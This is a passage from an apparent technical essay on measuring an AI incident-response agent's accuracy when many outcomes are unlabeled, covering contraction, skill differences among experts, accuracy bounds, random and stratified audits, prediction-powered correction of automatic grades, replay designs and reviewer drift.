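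Which judge hears a case in New York depends mainly on who is working in the courtroom that day. The researchers therefore grouped cases by courthouse, month and day of the week, and compared judges only within the same group. Within groups, defendants' recorded characteristics were not systematically related to the judge's leniency. The researchers used the 577 groups that had at least five judges, which averaged 909 cases each, and divided the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest about 61%.

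If judges ranked defendants by risk as the program did, stricter judges would detain the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release. The second-most-lenient fifth of judges could have made all its extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of those detentions came from that group. Contraction gave these results, averaged over the four stricter fifths.

| Compared with the most lenient judges | Increase in jailing | Fall in missed court dates |
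|---|---|---|
| What the stricter judges did | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Program's ranking, same fall in missed dates | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Program's ranking, same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

All these figures come from outcomes the courts recorded. To estimate what would happen if the program made every decision, the researchers also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, using the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. In the version published in 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the program could cut crime (in New York, missed court dates) by up to 24.7% with no more jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

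Hidden information could have distorted both results, so Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs of it. They trained a model only on defendants released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict outcomes for those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been unusually good at spotting risks missing from the records, the predictions would have been too low, but on average they were about right. The researchers also assumed the worst case, that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed a court date. The program still kept 58% of its estimated reduction in missed dates and 44% of its reduction in jailing, largely because most of the gain came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes were therefore known.

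The study has limits as a comparison of people and software. The judges already had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, so they weren't deciding unaided. They may also have cared about more than missed court dates, although the program's ranking reduced rearrests too, including those for violent crimes. Similarly, an engineer may act on a low-risk alert because the affected customer is important, and an evaluator who counts only outages would mark that as a mistake.

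The researchers also built a second model that predicted the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. Releasing defendants in the order this model gave worked better than the judges' real decisions. The judges saw things that the model didn't, such as a defendant's demeanor, but whatever made them depart from their usual pattern tended to make their decisions worse. Similarly, an agent trained on the trajectories of a company's engineers might outperform them by following their usual responses more consistently.

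### Whether on-call rotas are random enough

On-call rotas look promising for this purpose because a company usually fixes them before the incidents happen. Within one team, chance largely determines which engineer is on call when a faulty release arrives. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, something that changes the decision but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. This requires that the assignment be independent of anything unrecorded about the cases and that the decision-makers follow different rules in practice.

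Ordinary working habits can break the first condition. Teams look after different services, engineers swap shifts, and a manager may ask the most experienced person to cover a risky launch. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that workers at a child-abuse hotline may get very different calls on nights and weekends, and the same may well be true of on-call engineers. An evaluator should compare engineers only within the same team, period and hours, and then check whether the recorded features of the alerts predict who was on call, because if they do, the rota isn't random enough.

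Those restrictions leave small groups. In a team of six with 60 alerts a month, each engineer gets ten, and several of those may come from the same outage. The New York groups averaged nearly 13 judges. Some companies could improve the comparison by assigning on-call shifts at random, without changing how anyone handles incidents.

An engineer's choice is more complicated than a judge's, even when the rota is random. Contraction can compare acting with waiting, but it can't show whether a rollback would have worked better than draining traffic. The engineer may also affect what happens after closing an alert. One who keeps watching the graph for ten minutes will catch a real fault sooner than one who goes back to bed, and the evaluator could mistake that difference for better judgment about which alerts to close.

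### When responders differ in skill

The assumption of comparable judgment failed badly in a study of radiologists. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) examined 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US veterans' health system, where mostly chance determines which radiologist reads an image. Patients diagnosed with pneumonia get antibiotics, and often no one can tell afterward whether they had the disease. If the radiologist doesn't diagnose pneumonia and the patient returns with it within ten days, the records show a miss.

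Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in how cautious they were, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. A researcher who assumed equal skill and used the assignment of radiologists as an instrument would conclude that antibiotics make patients more likely to come back with pneumonia. Chan and colleagues estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in misses. They explain that less skilled radiologists diagnose more because the average radiologist considers a missed case about 6.7 times as bad as a needless diagnosis, so one who is often unsure has good reason to err on the side of treatment.

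On-call engineers who are unsure may likewise act on more alerts, so the most lenient engineer may also be the most skilled. Contraction would then overstate the agent's performance. If the stricter engineer in the example is less skilled and misses 10 problems instead of 6, even an agent that chooses alerts at random looks better than that engineer. Removing 10 of the lenient engineer's 90 closed alerts at random leaves 80, of which only 8 turn bad on average.

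The evaluator should therefore include random removal as a baseline, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. In the original example, random removal leaves 8 bad alerts and the agent's ranking leaves 4. With enough alerts, that gap would show that the ranking is informative, however skilled the two engineers are, but not that the agent is better than an engineer.

Chan and colleagues also give a test for differences in skill. If one of two people acts more often and still misses more, that person must be less skilled. For example, an engineer who acts on 20 alerts and misses 10 problems is less skilled than one who acts on 10 and misses 9. Someone who acts less often must also be less skilled if their extra misses outnumber the other person's extra actions, since ten extra actions can prevent at most ten misses. If the first engineer misses only 6 problems, neither condition applies, but the two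 may still differ in skill.

### Treating agreement between experts as a label

Contraction needs responders who disagree. When every engineer acts on a certain kind of alert, nobody sees what would have happened if they had waited, and reweighting doesn't help because there are no outcomes to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using the agreement in place of the missing outcomes. They train a model to predict how likely a human is to make the decision that reveals the outcome. Where that probability is very low (under 5% in their experiments), they treat the human decision as the correct label. Elsewhere they use the recorded outcomes.

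They tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Hotline workers either dismiss a call or send it for investigation, and the researchers knew whether a child had later been removed from the home only if the call was investigated. The added labels barely changed measured performance on the real data, because few calls were clear enough for nearly every worker to dismiss. The researchers then altered the data to include many such calls. A model trained only on recorded outcomes did very poorly on this data at some settings, and this showed only when the test data included the added labels.

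An incident archive usually contains only one engineer's decision per incident, so it doesn't directly show whether engineers agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) estimate agreement by training a model to predict the experts' decisions and measuring how much each expert's past cases influence a prediction. A confident prediction suggests agreement if it rests on cases from many experts, but not if it rests on those of a single busy engineer.

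Agreement is good evidence only if the experts are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that they may instead share a mistaken belief or a bias. We generally can't tell which from historical decisions. Suppose every engineer on a team follows the written procedure and restarts a program after a certain memory alert, although 30 of 100 such alerts would clear without action. An agent that correctly waited in those 30 cases would be marked wrong each time. This risk is greatest when engineers follow the same procedure or read the same agent's advice, because their agreement then provides little more evidence than one opinion.

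Results based on expert-opinion labels should therefore be reported separately. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where nobody observes how some patients would have recovered. It uses standard measures for cases with certain outcomes and, for the uncertain ones, experts' guesses about what would have happened. If an agent scores well only on the uncertain cases, its predictions may just match the experts' assumptions.

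### The range that missing labels allow

An evaluator who trusts none of these assumptions can still calculate the lowest and highest accuracy the agent could have. In the version of the worked example where the agent passes on the routine incidents it is unsure about, experts label 410 incidents and find the agent right on 274. The other 590 have no labels, so the agent's accuracy over the month could be anywhere from 27.4% (274/1,000), if it was wrong on all of them, to 86.4% (864/1,000), if it was right on all of them.

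The true figure of 84.5% lies inside this range, but so does almost any other figure of interest, including the human responders' 79.5%. The range is 59 points wide because 59% of the incidents have no label, and more months of data under the same routing rule don't narrow it. The range would still rule out some claims, such as a vendor's claim that the agent was right on 90% of this company's incidents that month.

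In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy narrow such ranges by limiting how much the unlabeled cases can differ from labeled ones with the same recorded features. One of their limits is a multiple of the rate among labeled cases. The agent is wrong on 20% of the labeled routine incidents and 40% of the labeled novel ones. At those rates, it would be wrong on 112 of the 560 routine incidents it kept and 12 of the 30 novel ones, or 124 in all. The paper applies the limit separately to each kind of case, but applying it to the total is simpler.

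| Assumption about the 590 unlabeled incidents | Range for the agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.4% to 86.4% |
| At most twice as many errors as the labeled rates imply (248) | 61.6% to 86.4% |
| No more errors than the labeled rates imply (124) | 74.0% to 86.4% |
| At most half as many (62) | 80.2% to 86.4% |

The labels don't determine which row is right. The third row is plausible because the agent keeps the incidents it is sure of, but an agent that is confidently wrong about a new kind of failure would violate its assumption. The evaluator can report the point at which the conclusion changes without choosing a row. Here the agent is certain to beat the humans' 79.5% if it makes no more than 68 errors on the 590 incidents, about 55% of the number implied by the labeled rates. Engineers who know the system can then judge whether an error count that low is believable. Rambachan,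 Coston and Kennedy call this threshold the "breakdown" level. They calculated it for a large Australian bank's credit score, which appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, to show how different the unseen cases would have to be for that gap to disappear.

A second outcome that is recorded for every case can narrow the range further. For a loan, this might be whether the applicant defaulted on a credit card, and for an incident agent, the verdict of an automated grader that checks every proposal. If the grader agrees with the experts on 95% of the labeled incidents, the evaluator can assume that it is equally reliable on the unlabeled ones. Suppose it marks 2% of those as wrong. With a 5% error rate, the true share lies between 3% and 7%, and the agent's accuracy over the month is between 82.3% and 84.6%. This range holds only if the grader is as reliable on the incidents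 that the agent kept as on the labeled ones. A grader built on a similar model may make the same mistakes as the agent.

### Combining responders without assuming equal skill

Differences between responders can also narrow a range, and this works even if the responders differ in skill. Suppose a third engineer joins the two from the contraction example, and each receives a comparable set of 100 alerts. The evaluator wants to know how many alerts would have turned bad if nobody had acted on any.

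| Engineer | Closed | Turned bad | Harmless | Would have turned bad without action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 9 | 81 | 9 to 19 |
| Stricter | 80 | 6 | 74 | 6 to 26 |
| Third | 85 | 2 | 83 | 2 to 17 |

If the sets really are alike, the number of bad alerts per 100 has to fit all three rows, so it must be between 9 and 17. The lenient engineer's record shows that at least 9 are bad, and the third engineer's shows that at least 83 are harmless. The stricter engineer, who acted on 20 alerts and missed 6 bad ones, therefore caught between 3 and 11 real problems and acted needlessly on the other 9 to 17. Lakkaraju and colleagues had suggested comparing an AI acting alone with the most lenient human, but D'Amour explains that the same kind of pooling gives a tighter range.

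This calculation is valid even if the engineers rank alerts in completely different ways, but it still depends on a fair rota. It also ignores chance, which matters a lot with 100 alerts each. An unlucky month for one engineer can move one end of the range past the true value, so the evaluator has to add a margin of error to both ends.

### Choosing between two agents despite missing labels

A company can sometimes tell that a replacement for its agent is better without knowing how accurate either one is. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez ask whether some alternative to an existing algorithm is better whatever the missing labels turn out to be. They fill in every missing label with the existing algorithm's decision, which treats that algorithm as correct in all those cases. This is the least favorable assumption for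 any alternative, so one that still performs better would do so however the labels were filled in.

The same reasoning works for two incident agents. Suppose a new agent is right on 40 more of the 410 labeled incidents than the old one, and the two propose different mitigations in only 30 of the other 590. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those incidents can't affect the comparison. If the old agent was right and the new one wrong in all 30 disagreements, the new agent is still right on 10 more incidents in the month. If the reverse is true, it is right on 70 more. Its lead is therefore between 1 and 7 percentage points, although the accuracy of each agent alone is uncertain by 59 points. These bounds also remove the advantage the new agent gets from a gold set full of incidents on which the old one had low confidence, because they cover all 1,000 incidents.

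Liu, Molinari and Velez solve a harder problem than this one. They look for a rule that is more accurate than an existing algorithm for each of two groups of people without treating the groups more unequally, and they can construct one when the algorithm fails their test. The paper is a preliminary draft from October 2026 and doesn't yet include a real application. Their result excludes kinds of cases with no observed labels, such as an incident type that the agent has taken over completely.

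### Fewer human decisions

All of these methods rely on human decisions, so they become less informative as the agent makes more of the decisions. The table assumes 1,000 alerts a month and an expert label for every alert that a human handles. For contraction, it also assumes that eight engineers share the human-handled alerts equally and that the evaluator compares the four more lenient engineers with the four stricter ones.

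| Alerts handled by humans each month | Width of the range with no assumptions | Time to detect 4 against 6 misses per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10 points | 4 months |
| 410 | 59 points | 9 months |
| 50 | 95 points | Over 6 years |

The table overstates how well contraction will work, because it assumes that engineers will disagree as much as before. Engineers who all read the same agent's notes will probably make more similar decisions, which leaves less variation for contraction to use. Their agreement is also weaker evidence, since it may only show that they all trust the agent. Limits like those of Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, which are set as a multiple of the labeled error rate, are of little use when that rate comes from a handful of incidents, and can't be calculated for an incident type with no labels.

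If the agent eventually handles every alert by one fixed rule, there are no longer lenient and strict responders to compare. A company could then run two versions of the agent with different thresholds for acting and assign alerts to them at random. Contraction would work again, but it would show only which version ranks alerts better, not whether either is better than a human.

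## Auditing and replaying a sample of the incidents the agent handled

When an agent handles most incidents, a company can still recover some of the missing evidence afterward by auditing or replaying a sample of them. In an audit, experts judge what the agent did. In a replay, an engineer works through the preserved incident from the start, without seeing the agent's work.

| | Audit | Replay |
|---|---|---|
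| What it adds | A label for the agent's action | The human decision missing from the record |
| What it compares | The agent with a standard | The agent with a person |
| Main cost | Some reading by an expert | A full investigation by an engineer |

Suppose the agent rolled back a release at minute 4. An auditor can judge whether the rollback was an acceptable mitigation. An engineer replaying the incident might choose to drain traffic instead, and reviewers can judge that choice too. But neither the audit nor the replay shows how long the outage would have lasted if someone had drained the traffic, because the stored telemetry comes from a system in which the agent rolled back the release.

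### A random audit of 59 incidents

Take the version of the worked example in which the agent keeps the routine incidents it is sure of. Experts found the agent right on 274 of the 410 incidents that humans handled, which left its overall accuracy anywhere from 27.4% to 86.4%. The company now draws 59 of the other 590 at random and has experts audit them. If 96.8% prove correct, the estimate for the whole month is

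(274 + 0.968 × 590) / 1,000 = 84.5%

The margin of error is 1.96 × 0.59 × √(0.968 × 0.032 / 59), or about 2.7 points. The formula multiplies by 0.59 because 410 of the 1,000 incidents all have labels and only the other 590 add uncertainty.

This precision depends on choosing the audited incidents at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes the range of accuracies consistent with the revealed labels from the margin that random sampling justifies. After the audit, 531 incidents still have no label, so based on the labels alone, the agent's accuracy could be anywhere from about 33% to 86%. The narrower estimate is justified because chance alone determined which 59 incidents were audited. If engineers pick the 59 themselves, perhaps because they looked interesting, the company can justify only the wider range.

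The 2.7-point margin also relies on a normal approximation, which works badly when errors are this rare. An audit of 59 incidents should find about two mistakes. With exactly two, the estimate is 84.4% and the approximate interval runs from 81.7% to 87.1%. The upper end is impossible because experts already know the agent was wrong on 136 incidents, so it can't score above 86.4%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tests several replacements for small samples, including the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. This interval contains every error rate at which a count as low as the observed one or lower, and a count as high or higher, would each have at least a 2.5% chance. It gives 79.5% to 86.2% for the month. Adjusting for the 59 being a tenth of the whole group raises the lower end to 79.8%. Either way, the lower end is about level with the human responders' 79.5%, whereas the approximation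 had suggested that the agent was clearly ahead.

About 13% of such audits would find no mistakes, and the usual formula would then give a margin of error of zero. In that case, a better upper limit for the true error rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of incidents audited. With 59 incidents audited, that is about 5%, or 30 of the 590 incidents.

Having engineers replay the same 59 incidents lets the company compare their choices with the agent's. If the engineers choose an acceptable mitigation in 47 incidents and the agent did so in 57, the agent leads by 17 percentage points on the incidents it handles. The margin of error is about 12 points if the two never failed on the same incident. The company was then probably right to give the agent these incidents, at least as far as the choice of action goes.

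### Which incidents to audit

Of the 590 incidents, 560 are routine, and the agent is wrong on 7 of them. The other 30 are novel, and it is wrong on 12. A simple random sample of 59 contains about three novel incidents on average, but it could contain one or five, which would change the estimated error rate a lot. Stratified sampling removes this source of chance by fixing the number drawn from each group and weighting each group's result by its size.

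| How the company divides 59 audits | Routine | Novel | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance | About 56 | About 3 | 2.7 points |
| In proportion to group size | 56 | 3 | 2.3 points |
| More from the less predictable group | 48 | 11 | 2.0 points |

The last row uses Neyman allocation, which gives each group audits in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the agent's error rate in that group. This product is about 62 for routine incidents and about 15 for novel ones, so novel incidents get nearly a fifth of the audits. Auditing all 30 novel incidents would leave only 29 audits for the routine ones, and the margin would rise back to about 2.3 points.

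The company doesn't know these error rates beforehand, but it can group incidents by the agent's logged confidence and guess a rate for each group. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because incidents are still drawn at random within each group. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) proposes updating the guesses as labels arrive. Its method focuses the next audits on the groups whose unresolved labels add most to the uncertainty, but keeps sampling from all the others. It also uses intervals that stay valid if the auditors stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

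The gain is often smaller than in this example. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) compared equal and unequal sampling rates for two groups, one in which a language model predicted human ratings well and one in which it predicted them poorly. Unequal rates reduced the number of human reviews needed by at most 12.9%.

Auditors should be wary of checking only suspicious cases. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes an audit of the reference answers in a benchmark of 508 database questions. Experts checked all 73 answers already flagged as suspect and found 40 defective. They also sampled 40 questions from a group nobody had examined and found 7.5% of the answers defective. The estimated defect rate for the whole benchmark was 17.5%, with an interval from 12.2% to 22.8%, and the unexamined group accounted for three-quarters of the estimate's variance. An incident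 team that audits only the cases its software flags would have no estimate for the group that matters most to the overall rate.

### Correcting automatic labels with a few expert ones

Software can grade every incident the agent handled, and experts can then measure how wrong its grades are. Google does something similar with its bronze, silver and gold data. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the gold set "mathematically calibrates" the silver one, but they don't give the calculation. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) provides a calculation that makes no assumptions about how the software assigns labels.

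Let f be the automatic label for a proposal and y the expert's, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The software has labeled N proposals that no expert has seen, and both have labeled another n, drawn at random. The estimate is

true precision = (1/N) × Σ f − (1/n) × Σ (f − y)

The first term is the observed precision on the unchecked proposals. The second is the software's average error on the checked ones, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals with the error pattern from the earlier Google example, the bronze labels mark 80% as right, and experts check 100 proposals. They find that 5 proposals marked right are wrong and 10 marked wrong are right, so the average of f − y is (5 − 10)/100, or −5%. Subtracting this error gives a corrected precision of 80% + 5% = 85%.

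The margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

which comes to 8.0 points. This is worse than ignoring the bronze labels, since the 100 expert labels alone give 7.0 points. The bronze labels are wrong as often as the agent is, so correcting them adds more noise than they remove.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains a version that avoids this by giving the automatic labels a weight λ:

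true precision = (λ/N) × Σ f + (1/n) × Σ (y − λf)

At λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the software, and at λ = 1 the formula is the original one. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and the best value depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree. With ρ for their correlation on the checked proposals and N now counting all the proposals, checked or not, the expert labels are worth as much as

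n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

labels would be without the software. Suppose Google's silver labels were wrong in only 4 of every 100 cases, split evenly between the two kinds of error.

| Automatic labels | ρ² | What 100 expert labels are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 7.0 points |
| Bronze, wrong in 15% of cases | 0.24 | 128 | 6.2 points |
| Silver, wrong in 4% of cases | 0.71 | 278 | 4.2 points |

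In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran several million simulated tests of such corrections and recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, the automatic labels aren't worth using. The bronze labels in the example fall between these two values. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 expert labels for each agent being compared.

The correction requires expert labels for a random sample of the incidents it's applied to, so labels from the 410 incidents that reached humans can't correct the software's grades for the other 590. The team also has to tune the grading software on incidents outside that sample. If the team tunes the software to match the sample's expert labels, those labels will understate the software's errors on the remaining incidents.

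The correction is needed even when an automatic judge agrees closely with experts. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which researchers usually call "almost perfect" agreement. Tests on its uncorrected scores still found a nonexistent difference between two systems about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. A judge can agree with people on most cases and still consistently favor one system, for example because that system writes longer explanations.

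Automatic judges may also miss the mistakes that matter most in an outage. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two human annotators independently agreed that agents had committed to an action too early in 10 test episodes. Both language-model judges passed all 10, while the benchmark's fixed scoring program marked all 10 as failures. The direction of a judge's errors also changed with the model and the information in its instructions, so a correction measured on one version of a judge doesn't apply to the next.

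### TEAM-DESIGN and the choice of replays

Audits and corrected labels measure the agent against a standard. A company choosing between an agent, a person and both together would ideally try all three on every incident, but that would cost too much. Khosravi and Huo designed a procedure, TEAM-DESIGN, to choose which incidents to replay and with which of the three.

They assume that the company currently has a human and an agent working together. Let T be the outcome of that workflow, for example 1 if it chose a correct mitigation and 0 if it didn't. The two missing outcomes are Y(human alone) and Y(agent alone), which gives two average gains:

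gain over human = E[T − Y(human alone)]

gain over agent = E[T − Y(agent alone)]

The company should keep the joint workflow only if it outperforms both unaided engineers and the agent alone by more than a minimum the company has set, which can be zero. Beating unaided engineers isn't enough to justify the workflow if the agent does better without them.

Every incident gets two replay probabilities, one for a human-only replay and one for an agent-only replay. Chance then decides on each separately, so an incident may get both, one or neither. For each of the two comparisons, the probability is

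q = √( w × s / (η × d² × c) )

Here s is the expected squared error in predicting the missing outcome from the incident's log, c is the cost of the replay, and d is the distance between the estimated gain and the required minimum. The weight w directs more money to the comparison that needs more evidence, and η is set so that the total matches the budget. The procedure then keeps each probability between a small minimum and 1.

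Because of the square root, other things equal, a replay that costs four times as much gets half the probability, and an incident whose missing outcome has four times the expected squared error gets twice the probability. Khosravi and Huo prove that, if the inputs are right, no other rule within the budget makes the harder of the two comparisons easier. In practice, s and d come from a pilot, a separate set of incidents on which the company runs all three arrangements.

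After the replays, each incident gets a score for each comparison:

score = T − m − (R/q) × (Y − m)

where m is the predicted outcome of the missing arrangement, Y its outcome in the replay, and R is 1 if the replay took place and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the workflow was right, the model gives a human alone an 80% chance of being right, and the replay probability is 0.2. Without a replay, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If a replay shows the human failing, the score is 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.2, and if it shows the human succeeding, the score is 0.2 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.8. When the 80% prediction is right, these two average out to 0.2 again. When it is wrong, the replays correct it.

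The average score in each comparison estimates the gain. The company subtracts 1.645 standard errors from each of the two averages and declares the workflow better only if both results still exceed the required minimum. This verdict is wrong only if a comparison whose true gain doesn't exceed the minimum passes its test, which happens at most about 5% of the time. The company therefore doesn't need the stricter threshold that testing two comparisons usually calls for. A misleading pilot wastes replays but doesn't raise the error rate.

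### Where TEAM-DESIGN helps and where it doesn't

Khosravi and Huo first checked whether the second comparison matters in practice. They reanalyzed 8,723 judgments in six clinical settings, four with chest X-rays and two with melanoma, where the data included assisted clinicians, unaided clinicians and the AI alone. Assisted clinicians did better on average than unaided ones in all six, though in two settings the difference could have been due to chance. They did worse than the AI alone in all six. A researcher who compared them only with unaided clinicians would have recommended the joint workflow even though the AI alone scored higher.

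A coding benchmark designed for collaboration showed the opposite. The agent alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. The benchmark publishes only totals, so it can't be used to test selective replay.

They therefore tested the replay rule on simulated tasks where a joint workflow really was better than both alternatives. The table gives the share of runs in which each method established that the joint workflow was better.

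| Setting | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison clearly harder | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both about equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Human replays cost 5 times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| Human replays cost 10 times as much | 37.6% | 37.0% | 29.0% |

Neyman allocation here accounts for cost and unpredictability but, unlike TEAM-DESIGN, not for how close each gain is to the minimum. When the two comparisons are equally hard, the pilot's estimates of that closeness are mostly noise, and TEAM-DESIGN does worse than both simpler methods. Its advantage over Neyman allocation also nearly disappears at a cost ratio of 10 to 1. The ratio could easily be higher in incident response, since a human replay takes an engineer's time and an agent replay takes some computing.

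On data built from a real chest X-ray study, TEAM-DESIGN estimated the harder gain more precisely than the other methods at every budget short of full replay. But it didn't reach the right verdict more often, because the gain was so small that even full replay couldn't confirm it in most runs.

The method also needs a lot of data. The main simulations used 3,000 tasks with an average of 0.4 replays each, or 1,200 replays. They also needed a pilot of 500 tasks, which required another 1,000 replays. With only 1,000 tasks, TEAM-DESIGN had no advantage. A company with 410 incidents a month in the joint workflow would need more than seven months to collect 3,000. A smaller company would do better to fix one probability for human replays and another for agent replays, record both, and use the same scores and test.

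The scores don't depend on which arrangement is in use, so a company whose agent already acts alone can treat that arrangement as T and replay incidents with a human alone and with a human working with the agent. But the outcome has to be something a replay can show, such as whether an engineer would have chosen a correct mitigation.

### Judging agents when nobody observes correctness

Experts cannot confirm whether some of an agent's decisions were correct. For example, after an outage, an agent might shorten a timeout to prevent a repeat. Whether that helps depends on its average effect on future requests, which nobody observes directly. In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) estimate without labels the share of such decisions that were correct.

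Their method needs experiments instead of the few true labels that prediction-powered inference requires. The company might run the old timeout on some servers and the new one on others, and turn each batch of measurements into an e-value. An e-value works like the payout on a bet against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, a stake of 1 pays back at most 1 on average, so a payout of 100 is strong evidence that the hypothesis is false. Each decision has two e-values, one for testing the hypothesis that the decision was correct and one for testing the hypothesis that it was wrong.

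In the simplest case, the agent makes M decisions and eᵢ is the e-value against decision i being correct. An upper bound on the share that were correct is

(1/M) × Σ max(1 − b × (eᵢ − 1), 0)

for any positive number b chosen in advance. If a decision was correct, eᵢ averages at most 1, so its term averages at least 1. If it was wrong, its term is never below 0. The total is therefore, on average, at least the true share. The second set of e-values gives a lower bound in the same way.

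These guarantees hold even if each decision depends on the results of earlier ones, and even if the company stops the agent as soon as something looks wrong. Ordinary significance tests usually assume neither happens. The method does assume that the agent makes a finite number of decisions and that the e-values are valid, meaning that each averages at most 1 when its hypothesis is true. If the servers with the new timeout also receive lighter traffic, both the e-values and the bounds will be wrong.

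Cho and colleagues tried this on two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which each proposed up to 50 changes to speed up a Python library. They counted a change as correct if it cut the average running time by at least a set percentage. With that threshold at 5%, they estimated that at least about 15% of Opus's changes and at most 11% of Haiku's were correct. Those bounds hold on average over many runs, but each model ran only once, so they are weaker evidence of a difference than two confidence intervals that don't overlap.

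For incidents, the method suits lasting changes such as new timeouts, alert thresholds and capacity limits, which a company can measure repeatedly, but not a mitigation during a single outage, because nobody can repeat the outage.

### When the reviewers change

In an audit, a change of reviewers can look like a change in the agent. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts job interviews by video. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, on criteria such as latency, audio quality and conversation structure. Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May and scored about half of most batches after that.

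On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. The raw average was therefore almost flat, rising by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who did the scoring, the agent's score rose by 0.102 a month, or 0.53 over the whole period. The effect was clearest from early May to mid-August, when the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 but the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34, so the raw score rose by only 0.13. A manager who looked at the raw score could have concluded that five months of engineering work had achieved very little.

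Reviewers A and B had scored the same batches, which made it possible to separate the two effects. Taken alone, reviewer A's scores also rose by 0.124 a month, which a change of reviewers can't explain. Users' complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to other technical complaints, which also suggests that the interviews improved. Some of the improvement could still come from a different mix of interviews, because the share for software jobs rose from 17% to 27% in the spring. The paper is also preliminary and covers only one company's agent.

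Subtracting a single number for strictness wouldn't have fixed the scores, because B wasn't harsher than A on every question. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher on latency, but the two agreed closely on whether the video froze, and B reported fewer critical failures. The reviewers differed most on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. Incident auditors should therefore record whether the agent checked for a recent release before acting, rather than judge whether its investigation was thorough.

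The remedy takes little extra work. At least one reviewer should stay on across all batches of audits, and two people should independently score some of the same incidents, so that an evaluator can estimate each reviewer's strictness before comparing months. The same applies to automatic judges. Zhang and Esposito treat each new version of a judge as a new rater, which should score some of the old incidents before it replaces the previous version.

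### Expired records, hindsight and the agent's own account

The best time to draw the audit sample is when each incident closes, because the company can then save the telemetry for the selected incidents before it expires. If it waits, some of the sampled incidents may have no usable record, and those incidents may not be typical. Suppose 6 of the 59 have no usable record and the agent was right on 51 of the other 53. The estimate for the month is 84.4% if the agent was right on all six and 78.4% if it was wrong on all six. This six-point range is in addition to sampling error. Replacing the six with incidents that have better records would hide this uncertainty.

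A record can also be misleading. In the interview study, a candidate who reconnected could trigger a second recording that overwrote the first, and reviewers may have marked the gap as a failure by the agent. Incident auditors need a way to report a faulty record without counting it against the agent.

Hindsight affects audits more than replays. Auditors tend to think a rollback was the obvious choice if they know it ended the outage, and that the agent should have expected it to fail if they know it failed. The auditor should first see only the telemetry up to the agent's first change and list the acceptable mitigations, and only then learn what the agent did and what happened next. An engineer doing a replay needs the same cutoff and should be someone who doesn't remember the incident. Even so, engineers may do better in a replay than they would have at three in the morning with angry customers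 and a five-minute deadline.

At Google, AI Operator displays each step of its reasoning in a central interface. The experiments on anchoring suggest that an auditor who reads this reasoning first is likely to lean toward the agent's answer. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) audited 1,000 research papers that software had labeled. The reviewer saw the source text but not the software's labels or reasons. The resulting correction cut one of the software's main counts to about 42% of its original value.

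An auditor who also grades the investigation should open the agent's reasoning only after recording a verdict on the action. The company can also have a second engineer replay, say, 20 of the 59 audited incidents and independently list the acceptable mitigations. If the auditors often accept actions missing from the second engineer's list, someone should review those cases again. Either the list is incomplete or the auditors accepted the actions because of the agent's explanation.

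## Repeating the evaluation as the agent's role grows

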